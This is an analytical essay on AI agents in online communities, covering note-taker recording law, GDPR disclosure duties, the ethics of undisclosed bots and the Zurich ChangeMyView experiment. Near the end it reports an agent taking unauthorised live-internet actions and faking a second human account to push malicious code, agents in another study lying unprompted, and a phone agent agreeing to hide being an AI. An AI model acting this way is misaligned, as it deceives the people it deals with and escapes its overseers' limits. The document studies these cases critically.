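
### Meetings with an AI note-taker

Note-taking agents join video calls, or listen on a participant's computer, and produce a transcript. They rarely say anything, and people forget about them. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes how a New Jersey engineering firm dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in a remote meeting. Her colleagues kept talking after she left, and the note-taker, Fireflies.ai, then sent her a transcript in which one of them hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She is suing for discrimination.

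Recording-consent law already requires notice in many meetings. The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states require everyone's consent, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains. California requires it for confidential conversations and separately bans outsiders from intercepting messages in transit.

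Much of the litigation is about whether the company behind the software counts as a third party. If the note-taker works like the host's own tape recorder, the host is the one recording. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a 2025 case about an AI that took pizza orders by phone, a federal judge in California instead applied a "capability" test, as Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports. Under this test, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if nobody has shown that it did. That seems sensible, because a caller can find out little about what happens to her words.

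A federal court in Illinois was more lenient in January 2026, when it dismissed a federal wiretap claim against the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. According to Inside Class Actions, the court considered using call data to improve the AI incidental to providing the service.

The most important case on note-takers concerns Otter.ai. People who attended meetings but had no Otter account say Otter recorded them without their consent and used the recordings to train its AI. Otter replied it was acting for the meeting's host. In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main wiretapping and privacy claims go ahead and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, as MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports. She also required plaintiffs who alleged a confidential conversation to say what it was about. She decided only that the plaintiffs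 had made a plausible allegation, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) makes clear, and they still have to prove it. Clifford Chance goes too far in describing the ruling as a finding that Otter was an eavesdropper.

Otter's bot appears in the meeting, but its rival Granola takes the sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers. Granola faces a lawsuit filed in July 2026, and the plaintiff says the company advertises the product as invisible. Granola can post a message in the meeting's chat or put a watermark on the video, but only if the customer turns these on. The plaintiff also argues that breaking California's law is itself a wrongful purpose, which would cancel the customer's consent under the federal act. If courts accept this, one-party consent will protect very few hidden note-takers in states that require everyone's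 agreement.

Telling people that they are being recorded may not be enough, either, if they don't know who will receive the recording and why. Bleicher and Landis describe a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She is suing SoundHound, whose AI answered, because nobody told her that an outside AI firm would receive the recording and use it to improve its products.

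Some corporate lawyers now remove AI note-takers before a meeting begins, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). In other meetings, whoever brings the note-taker should ask for permission at the start and say which company keeps the transcript and whether that company trains AI on it. This takes a few seconds and would probably not ruin an honest meeting.

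### What European law requires of a silent reader

European data protection law applies to forum posts as well as conversations. Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets disclosure duties for organisations that obtain personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, even if the data is public. Pseudonymous posts count as personal data if someone could reasonably link them to a person, and experiments like that of Lermen and colleagues make it harder to claim that nobody could.

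Article 14 requires the organisation to tell people who it is, why it is using their data and on what legal basis, what kinds of data it holds, where it got them and who will receive them. The organisation must also explain their rights, including any right to object. It has at most a month to do this, and less if it contacts the people or passes the data on sooner. Article 14 contains no general duty to say that an AI did the reading.

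An exception applies if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research and statistics, or if it would seriously impair the aims of the work. Researchers who rely on it must have safeguards, such as collecting no more than they need and replacing names with codes. They must also take other steps to protect people, including publishing the information they would otherwise have sent to each person. So the exception mostly lets researchers replace individual messages with a public notice, and it gives little support for secrecy.

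Regulators have enforced Article 14 against companies that copy public data. In 2019 the Polish data protection authority fined Bisnode, which had taken details of millions of business owners from public registers and notified only those whose email addresses it had. Of the roughly 90,000 people it notified, more than 12,000 objected. These were business owners rather than patients, but the figure suggests that people care about data collection without notice once they learn of it.

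### The drug maker's silent months

The drug maker should have given notice before its agent began to read the patients' forum, because it is collecting health information, can link each member's posts over several years, and has a commercial interest in what it learns. If it kept only a count of the people who mentioned nausea, a note to the moderators would probably be enough.

A suitable notice would name the company, explain that its AI reads and records posts about the tablet, say what the company does with the records and tell members how to keep their posts out. If any members live in the EU, the company probably also has to message them individually. It could do that through their forum accounts, so it would have trouble claiming that this takes disproportionate effort. A study meant to sell more tablets is also unlikely to qualify for the scientific research exception. The GDPR requires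 a further justification for using health data, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the data public. It is debatable whether posting under a pseudonym on a patients' forum counts as clearly making the data public.

The best objection to a notice is that some members would stop writing, and other patients would lose their advice. That loss matters, but those members would stop because they don't want the company to have their posts, and a company that reads without telling them takes that decision away from them. The company may have a good reason to read, since patients sometimes report side effects that trials missed. It can give that reason in the notice, and some members would probably be glad that someone at the company was reading their complaints.

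## Agents that take part: whether silence about being an AI deceives

An agent that only reads doesn't change what members believe about their audience. When it posts, its message leads readers to believe that a person wrote it. The operator can reply that this isn't deception as long as the agent never claims to be human. Whether the operator is right depends on what counts as deception and on what community members expect of one another.

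### Lying, misleading and staying silent

Philosophers have traditionally defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. Don Fallis, in *What Is Lying?* (2009), dropped the intention to deceive. On his account, you lie if you state something you believe to be false and you believe a norm against doing so applies to the conversation. A student who denies cheating to a dean who already has the proof is therefore lying, but an actor on a stage is not. On either definition, a company that has its agent post "I'm a patient too" is lying.

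A speaker can also mislead people by saying something true. In a common example, men hunting Saint Athanasius met him on a river, failed to recognise him and asked where Athanasius was. He told them that Athanasius wasn't far away. Many people think this is more respectable than lying, since the hunters inferred for themselves that he was someone else. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that it generally isn't, because the speaker tries to produce the same false belief either way.

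Silence is harder to classify. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), counted letting someone keep a false belief as deception. Thomas Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), requires the deceiver to cause the belief, so withholding information is usually not enough. A reasonable middle position is that deception by omission means leaving someone in a false belief that you know of and rely on, without stating anything false. A shopkeeper who overhears a customer get the date of Easter wrong and says nothing would be deceiving the customer if every uncorrected mistake counted, but not under this definition, because he gains nothing from the mistake.

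A rough test of whether an agent relies on being mistaken for a human is whether its plan would still work if everyone knew it was an AI. An agent that answers programming questions with code that readers can run would probably be just as useful if it were labeled as an AI. The label would probably make an agent less useful if it needs people to confide in it or to count it as one of them.

These definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, and it is unclear whether software has either. This matters little if a human planned the disguise, because the human's intentions are enough. For agents that mislead people on their own, *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses a definition based on behaviour. An agent attempts to deceive if it systematically tries to make someone believe something false. It can do this by making false claims that its own information contradicts, or by misdirection,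 which means offering a true consideration in place of its real reason.

### The argument from assumed humanity

The case against undisclosed agents that take part in a community goes like this:

1. Members assume that they are talking to people.
2. The operator knows this and relies on it.
3. It matters to members whether they are talking to a person.
4. Knowingly relying on a false belief that matters to someone is deception.
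5. Deception needs a justification.

If all of this is true, an operator who sends in an undisclosed agent has to justify it. The argument does not show that doing so is always wrong, and each of its steps is open to challenge.

People who accept pseudonyms on a forum haven't thereby agreed that there may be no person behind one. An operator may object that its agent breaks no promise, because nobody on a pseudonymous forum was promised true identities. Members of a patients' forum do accept that "Marie, 34" could be a man of 60, but a pseudonym conceals which person is writing, usually so that the person can be honest about an illness. The objection does succeed where conventions are looser, such as on a role-playing server where everyone writes as a character. Readers there don't take an unlabelled agent's claim to be a wizard literally, though they might still mind discovering that they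 were the only human in the game.

Another objection is that the quality of an argument does not depend on who makes it. If an agent points out a real flaw in a clinical trial, it would be a fallacy to dismiss the point because software made it. Readers who can check an argument for themselves lose little by not knowing its author.

But much of what people write in a community is testimony or agreement rather than argument. If a member writes of a tablet, "I took it and the nausea passed", the value of the post depends on somebody having taken the tablet. Agreement among forty members is evidence only if they are forty different people. Even when the arguments are sound, an operator can mislead readers about the debate by posting a thousand on one side and none on the other.

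Members also put effort into replies because they hope to help or persuade someone. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, quotes a concern from one paper that trust in a group breaks down if some of its members may be software, with no capacity for "genuine transformation or human vulnerability". Whether a conversation can change an AI is debatable. But an agent that a drug maker has set up to promote a tablet will keep promoting it however good the replies are, so a member who spends an evening writing one has wasted that time.

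An agent's silence about being an AI is like that of a forum member who recommends a tablet without mentioning that she works for its maker. Most people would say that she should have mentioned it. An operator could also compare the agent to members who don't announce their religion or age, which nobody calls deception, but readers usually assume nothing in particular about those, and nothing depends on them. Carson's stricter definition doesn't help the operator much either, because the agent's post causes the false belief. It does help an operator who simply forgot to add a label. He has been careless, but "deception" is probably too strong a word unless he finds out and still doesn't add one.

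Finally, some deceptions need little justification, such as surprise parties and bluffs in poker, which all the players consent to. This is consistent with the argument, which only puts the burden of justification on the deceiver.

### Whether people can tell

An undisclosed agent doesn't deceive anyone who can see that it is an AI. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested whether people can tell an AI from a human in text conversations (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). In each of 1,023 games, a participant exchanged messages with a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Guessing would produce 50%. Meta's LLaMa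 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona, and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human only 36% of the time. Its success therefore depended heavily on someone telling it to pass as human, which makes it harder for an operator to claim that an agent did so convincingly by accident. The test lasted only five minutes, but participants had an advantage over forum members because they knew that one of their two conversation partners was an AI and were trying to identify it.

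Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested a setting closer to a forum in *LLMs Among Us* (2024). They put people and AI accounts together on a server running Mastodon, a social network, for three rounds of four days each. Participants knew that some accounts were AI, yet classified accounts correctly only 42% of the time. An account's assigned persona affected people's judgements much more than its AI model did. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people to pick out the bots' posts in discussion threads. Participants again did poorly, although AI text made some of them uneasy even when they couldn't identify it.

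Some people are much better at this. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often used AI for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. But those readers had whole articles and were looking for signs of AI, whereas the question about nausea on the patients' forum is two sentences long.

AI companies have since replaced the models in all these studies with much more capable ones, so people may well do worse now. A case from July 2026 shows how someone can expose an agent without recognising it as one. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that posed as software developers to get malicious code into a real project. According to Willison (2026), who reproduces part of the institute's technical paper, a bystander warned publicly that the code contained malware.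 Anyone with the right skills could examine that code, but readers of an invented story about nausea have nothing comparable to check.

If people know that they can't tell AI accounts from human ones, they may stop assuming that accounts are human, and silence would then no longer deceive them. But they have little evidence for deciding how suspicious to be. *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on bots, cites Meta's estimate that about 3% of its accounts were fake in late 2024, and an estimate that 25% to 68% of Twitter accounts were bots in 2022.

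However, suspecting that some accounts are bots isn't the same as knowing that a particular account is one. Everyone knows that some banknotes are forged, but it is still dishonest to pay with one. An operator who disguises an agent must also expect that enough people will still believe the disguise. If a community came to expect bots everywhere, silence would stop being deceptive there, but a patient telling a true story would have trouble being believed.

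### Counterfeit people and red flags

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this loss of trust was the main danger. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that governments should outlaw making or distributing AI that passes for human, much as they outlaw counterfeit money. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as someone with beliefs and wishes. If fakes become common, citizens won't know whom to trust, and Dennett thought democracy couldn't survive this. He wanted severe penalties, and hidden marks like the patterns that stop copiers from reproducing banknotes.

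The comparison with counterfeit money explains how an undisclosed agent can do harm even if nobody who talks to it is worse off, because each fake makes real people a little less credible. The comparison fits less well when users know they are talking to an AI. A realistic AI that identifies itself is more like stage money. Someone who uses one to practise job interviews, for example, gets a realistic partner without being deceived. Rules should therefore forbid passing an AI off as a person, rather than realism itself.

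The AI researcher Toby Walsh had proposed a milder rule in *Turing's Red Flag* (2016). Under it, designers would make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems would identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He named the rule after an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag, a slightly awkward choice because people mostly remember that law as an overreaction that held back cars.

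Walsh's rule is easier to apply than the argument from assumed humanity because nobody has to prove what the operator intended, or that the false belief mattered. It therefore covers careless operators too. It also applies to harmless agents, such as the one that answers programming questions, but a label is a very small burden for them. On a forum, "the start of any interaction" is too narrow, because people arrive in the middle of threads and would need to see the label on every post. The rule also requires an agent to disclose only that it is an AI, so the drug maker could comply without ever mentioning that it makes the drug.

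### Contributions that count only because a person makes them

Votes, petition signatures and answers to opinion surveys have value only if each one comes from a person. In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on its smoking and vaping plans. It received 118,756 responses and concluded that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the data in these responses didn't fit the route a person would have taken through the form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

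In October 2026, Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published an analysis of the false responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based on a freedom of information request (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). All but two of the false responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of these responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses they accepted were in favour.

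News reports called the programs AI, but Maani and Gilmore did not identify the technology, and a simple script can tick boxes. They also couldn't identify who was responsible or independently check the government's classification. The case is still useful because the harm didn't depend on how sophisticated the software was.

The false responses left all 27 of the form's comment boxes blank. They made no argument, so nobody can defend them by saying that an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. They could affect only the count, which was worthless unless each response came from a person. If an AI had written a sound objection in one of the boxes, officials would have had a reason to read it but would still have had to leave it out of the percentages.

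A response from a real person doesn't always show what that person thinks. During an Irish consultation on tobacco and vaping, people complained that a vaping company was rewarding customers with vouchers for sending in responses. Some said shop staff had submitted answers for them that they hadn't seen (The Irish Times, 2024). In Australia, more than a quarter of individual vapers' submissions to a consultation contained text from an industry campaign, according to a news report republished by SEATCA, a tobacco control alliance. People who send a campaign's text have at least decided to send it. The Irish customers who hadn't seen their answers hadn't chosen them, so those responses were about as informative as the bots'.

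The UK consultation also asked every respondent about links to the tobacco industry. Officials published the views of the 307 who declared such links but did not consider those views when setting policy. Nobody doubted that these respondents were human, but officials cared about whom they might be speaking for.

### Edited drafts, invented lives and direct questions

People who post AI-written text under their own names are a less clear case than bots. The Zurich researchers claimed that their accounts were not bots because humans reviewed the posts. A good way to judge these cases is to ask what readers believe about the author and whether it is true. Readers of a post about an illness believe that the author has it and means what the post says. If a patient gets an AI to phrase her own experience and checks the result, both beliefs are true, and she has no more reason to mention the AI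 than to mention a spell-checker. Both beliefs are false when an employee approves a story about an invented patient, however carefully he reads it.

Someone who asks an AI for an argument, agrees with it and posts it falls between these cases. Readers correctly believe that a person holds the view, though they may give him too much credit for thinking of it. That seems harmless in most discussions but less so in an essay competition, where entrants compete for that credit. If he posts similar arguments from five accounts, readers also believe that five people agree, which is false even if he wrote every word himself.

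An agent that claims a lived experience makes a false statement, and labeling it as an AI only partly fixes the problem. In January 2025 Meta faced criticism over Liv, an AI persona that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. Meta had marked the profile as AI, so a careful reader would have known the children weren't real. But critics objected that a company with a mostly white team of programmers was speaking as a member of a group it didn't belong to. Some called it "digital blackface", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. On a patients' forum, someone might also read the story and miss the label. An agent can avoid these problems by attributing experiences to the people who had them, for example by writing that several members reported nausea for about two weeks and linking to their posts.

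When someone asks an agent directly whether it is human, silence is no longer ordinary reticence. Answering "yes" is a lie, replying "I'm just someone who cares about this" is an attempt to mislead, and changing the subject would mislead most people in much the same way. An agent should answer truthfully even if its operator has told it to keep other things confidential, and it can decline to name a client without denying that it is an AI. The exception is a game that the person asking set up and can end, in which the agent may claim to be human.

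Instructions alone may not make an agent answer truthfully. The California committee describes a telephone agent from Bland AI that was supposed to disclose that it was an AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, testers easily got it to agree to hide this from a patient, and it assured them that "Jessica won't even know she's talking to an AI agent."

If an operator promises only that its agent will admit to being an AI when asked, the promise protects few people, even if the agent always keeps to it. People have to suspect the account before they ask, and a good disguise prevents suspicion. Those who do suspect it risk insulting a real patient by asking. On a forum, one person may ask in a private message and get the truth while a thousand others still believe a person wrote the posts.

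### The question about nausea and the invented recovery

The agent deceives by omission when it asks about nausea, just as the sociologist would have by asking the same question. The woman who halved her dose was free not to reply, as the company might point out, but she chose to reply based on who she thought was asking.

Her mistake about the agent's nature is only part of the problem, because a human asking on the company's behalf would have misled her in nearly the same way. At this stage, the argument from assumed humanity therefore supports a duty to disclose the company and its purpose as much as the use of AI. The question could begin, "I'm an AI agent collecting side effects for the company that makes this tablet."

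Posing as a recovered patient is lying under any of the definitions. The company's best defence might be that the story is true on average, if nausea did pass within two weeks for most patients in its trials. But then it could post the trial results under its own name. Members would treat those results with some caution because they come from the seller, and the disguise avoids that caution. Members also go to the forum to find out what happened to other people there, which even a true average wouldn't tell them.

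The agent's upvotes deceive people in the same way as the false consultation responses, although they can't be lies because they contain no statement. Members read the vote total as the number of people who found a post helpful. Forums generally show totals without labeling each vote, so saying on the agent's profile that it is an AI would not correct the number. The agent should not vote unless the forum counts its votes separately.

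### Agents that deceive people without instructions to do so

In the cases so far, the operator planned the disguise, but in AISI's incident nobody did. The institute ran hacking challenges 122 times to measure what seven AI models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the conditions differed from those in which the public uses the models.

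In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. It created one account to propose the code and another to vouch for it. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the second account as "masquerading as another human user". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that the agent timed the second account's post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm from the incident.

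AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute thinks the agent did so to complete a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Their instructions did not rule out manipulating people.

The agent repeatedly considered whether it was in a simulation. At one point it concluded that it was probably on the real internet but continued anyway, according to DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026). AISI saw only summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may not reflect it accurately, and says it can't be certain what the agent believed.

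A sincere belief that the maintainer was fictional would matter on Fallis's definition, because the agent would have been more like an actor, speaking where the norm against false statements doesn't apply. In four other incidents that Anthropic has described, Claude had better grounds for such a belief, because its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access. But an agent that thinks the people are probably real, or hasn't made up its mind, doesn't have this excuse, because the risk of harming a real person calls for more certainty than that. On Taraz and colleagues' behavioural definition, the agent attempted to deceive the maintainer whatever it believed, and the maintainer faced the same fake accounts either way.

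The argument from assumed humanity doesn't quite fit AISI, because the institute neither knew about the false identities nor relied on them. Its fault was failing to prevent them. It admits it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it is now adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. A disclosure norm that covered only operators who deliberately disguise their agents would miss cases like this one, so operators should also have to take reasonable steps to stop their agents from posing as people.

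Agents can also mislead people in more ordinary work. Taraz and colleagues simulated a company in which employees let personal agents decide who would do which task. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed women at the company. Another agent kept asking them for reasons. Of the 135 agents that ran on openly available models and tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. They could have declined to explain, as some did. It is hard to blame an agent for protecting someone, but the experiment suggests that having a secret to keep and being questioned repeatedly may be enough to make an agent lie.

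The drug maker could easily create the same conditions. Suppose it gave its agent only two instructions, to find out why patients stop taking the tablet and to keep the company's name confidential. A member asks the agent why it wants to know, and the agent replies that it has the illness too. The company didn't plan that lie, but after the 2026 results it should have seen the risk. If the company reads the transcript and keeps the answers, it is relying on the lie from then on.

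## Consent from individuals and from communities: the ChangeMyView experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. Nobody there had given informed consent, which is agreement by someone who knows what will happen and is free to refuse. The forum also had a rule against undisclosed AI, so the researchers lacked consent from the community as a group as well as from the people they tried to persuade.

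On r/ChangeMyView, someone posts an opinion and other members try to change it. Every direct reply has to challenge the opinion in some way. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta".

### How the researchers produced their comments

The researchers have never named themselves publicly. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a mostly automated process. A model first discarded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

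- Generic: the models saw only the post's title and text.
- Personalization: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community Aligned: the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Before each comment was posted, a researcher read it to check that it was not harmful.

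In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and "agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Another prompt from their plans, quoted in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences.

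The accounts used that permission. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces comments by accounts posing as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Under a post about sexual violence against men, another account posed as a man who said that a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15 and that he was not especially traumatised. The prompt's distinction between facts and personas fails here, because someone reading that thread would take it as fact that this man was abused and came out all right, and would see that as the main reason to listen to him.

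### How many comments there were

Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but within two weeks 21 had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The remaining 13 made about 10 to 15 posts a day, which the researchers called negligible on a forum that gets 7,000 posts a day.

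Published totals differ, partly because they date from different times. In the draft, written while the experiment was still running, the researchers reported answering 1,061 posts. They later reported a final figure of 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. After the study became public, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, in which Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 from 33 accounts. Nobody seems to have explained the missing 251, but the archive may be incomplete, because Reddit removed some of the accounts early and hundreds of comments disappeared once the story broke.

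### What the deltas can show

According to the draft, 17% of the generic replies, 18% of the personalised replies and 9% of the replies in the community's style won a delta, compared with 3% of human replies. The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from these figures.

The comparison between the three conditions is fairly reliable because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. It suggests that profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, gained the researchers almost nothing, since the margins of error for the generic and personalised replies overlap almost completely (12% to 23% and 13% to 25%).

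The comparison with humans is much weaker, because the researchers did not assign any posts to human writers. They compared their own comments with all direct replies by members, including hasty ones. Each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts and usually arrived early. According to the draft, the results hold up after accounting for timing, but that addresses only part of the problem.

The researchers also left out every post that was later deleted, which reduced their sample from 1,061 to 478. If people who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, this made the AI look more persuasive than it was. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a copy of a 404 Media article, says the researchers later reported 137 deltas in total. For 1,783 comments, that is a rate of 7.7%, about half the average of the three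 rates in the draft. This rate is still well above 3%, and it includes comments that few people could see, but the difference shows that the result depends heavily on what the researchers count.

Willison also objects that the models could invent whatever experiences suited the argument, whereas human members mostly have to argue from their own. The experiment may therefore show that people who make up stories win more debates, whether or not they use AI.

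Even a fair comparison would show only that a poster publicly credited a comment. A delta doesn't measure how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted. Posters on this forum have also asked others to persuade them, so they may be easier to persuade than most people, or they may just be more polite in acknowledging other people's arguments.

The draft also reports that no user ever suspected that AI wrote the comments. That is worrying, but the platform was less thoroughly fooled than its users, since it removed more than half of the accounts within their first two weeks.

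### What the archive contains

Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the archive suggests that invented experience was routine. They found that 42.9% of comments claimed an identity and 64.7% appealed to something the writer had supposedly seen or lived through. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials, so the supposed trauma counsellor was unusual. Invented anecdotes are effective lies because other members have no way to check them, whereas they can question a self-described lawyer about the law.

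Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed took their human comparison from those studies rather than from the same threads, and used an AI model for the labelling. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. The archive doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, and they did not test whether invented experience won more deltas, so Willison's explanation remains plausible but unproven.

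### The ethics committee, the moderators and Reddit

The researchers had consulted the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which in April 2024 reviewed their project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The Reddit study was one of the project's four parts and the only one with bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but it can only give advice. The researchers later said that the committee had approved their approach, and they admitted breaking the forum's rule.

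In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators and asked to debrief the members. The moderators objected, and The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) recounts the argument that followed, which lasted more than a month. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise publicly, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission for such studies. They also alleged that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee reviewed to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

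The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with communities before experiments. It said it had no power to stop publication. The university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. On April 26, in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators told the members everything except the researchers' names.

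The researchers defended themselves on Reddit, arguing that people who agree to take part in an experiment, often for money, behave differently from people who don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. Propagandists won't ask for consent, they said, so researchers can't ask for it either if they want a realistic test of what AI propaganda can do. They added that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a person had checked every comment.

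Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers agreed not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they also issued a fuller apology. One researcher told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

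The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers, not the university, were therefore responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The results of the university's inquiry and of Reddit's legal demands do not seem to be public.

The moderators opposed publication because they thought it would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments. Their argument is reasonable, but the outcome is unsatisfactory because the draft still circulates with its striking headline figure and no named author has to defend it.

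### The US conditions for a waiver of consent

Swiss rules governed the study, so the US Common Rule had no force over it. The American conditions for a waiver of consent are still a useful test because they say when researchers may skip asking. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four from an older version of the rule. (The current version adds another, for studies that use identifiable private information.)

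The research must involve no more than minimal risk, which roughly means no more than people face in daily life. Members of a debating forum face attempts to persuade them every day, and some of those attempts probably came from liars or bots already. Many of the comments were trivial, such as one defending the quality of Costco's chicken, and surely met this condition. This is less clear for the invented abuse survivor, because the researchers had no idea who was reading that thread or what state they were in. Milgram could at least see when a subject was in distress. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disputes that deceiving people in online communities is low-risk.

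The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Every waiver takes away the chance to refuse, so this condition must concern their other rights. The experiment failed it most clearly by profiling people. A model guessed their ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and comments, and the researchers used the guesses to argue with them. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about possible violations of the law, although she had not opened a formal investigation at that point. Members could also expect the forum's rule on AI to protect them.

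A waiver of consent requires that the research be impracticable without it. This is the researchers' strongest point, since a warning on each comment would have made the experiment impossible as designed. But it only explains why they didn't ask the posters for consent. They could have asked the moderators without alerting the posters. The moderators say they would have refused, but an expected refusal can't count as impracticability. If it did, researchers could skip consent whenever they expected people to object. Whether the condition is met also depends on how narrowly researchers define their question. They need unaware participants to study how unaware members of this forum respond to AI, but not to study how persuasive AI is.

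Finally, researchers must give subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate. The Zurich team planned to do this and contacted the moderators soon after the experiment ended. But a forum announcement reaches only the members who come back to read it, so someone who changed their mind in January because of a personal story may never learn that an AI made it up. The moderators had wanted to leave the AI comments up so that people could see what they had replied to, but Reddit removed them.

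### Who can speak for a forum

Community permission is a group's agreement, usually given through its moderators or published rules, and is separate from each member's consent. It isn't obvious who can give it, because Reddit's moderators are volunteers whom members generally don't elect, and nobody polled ChangeMyView's 3.8 million members about AI research.

The published rule against undisclosed AI is better evidence of what the community had agreed to than the moderators' opinion is. It applied before the experiment began, and anyone who disliked it could have gone elsewhere. Members who assumed the commenters were people were relying on it. Reddit also requires users to follow the rules of each forum they post in, so the researchers had to follow this one.

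Apart from Reddit's terms, there is a moral reason why a community's refusal should bind researchers. Building a forum where strangers argue politely takes years of mostly unpaid work. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* pointed out that the researchers could have started their own forum with looser rules, but probably would not have attracted enough people. They needed r/ChangeMyView because its moderators and members had already made it work, which gives them a strong claim to decide how outsiders use it.

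This claim has limits. Moderators should not be able to veto a study of whether they delete criticism of themselves, because they have an obvious interest in refusing. A refusal also carries less weight when someone only reads an open page than when they post.

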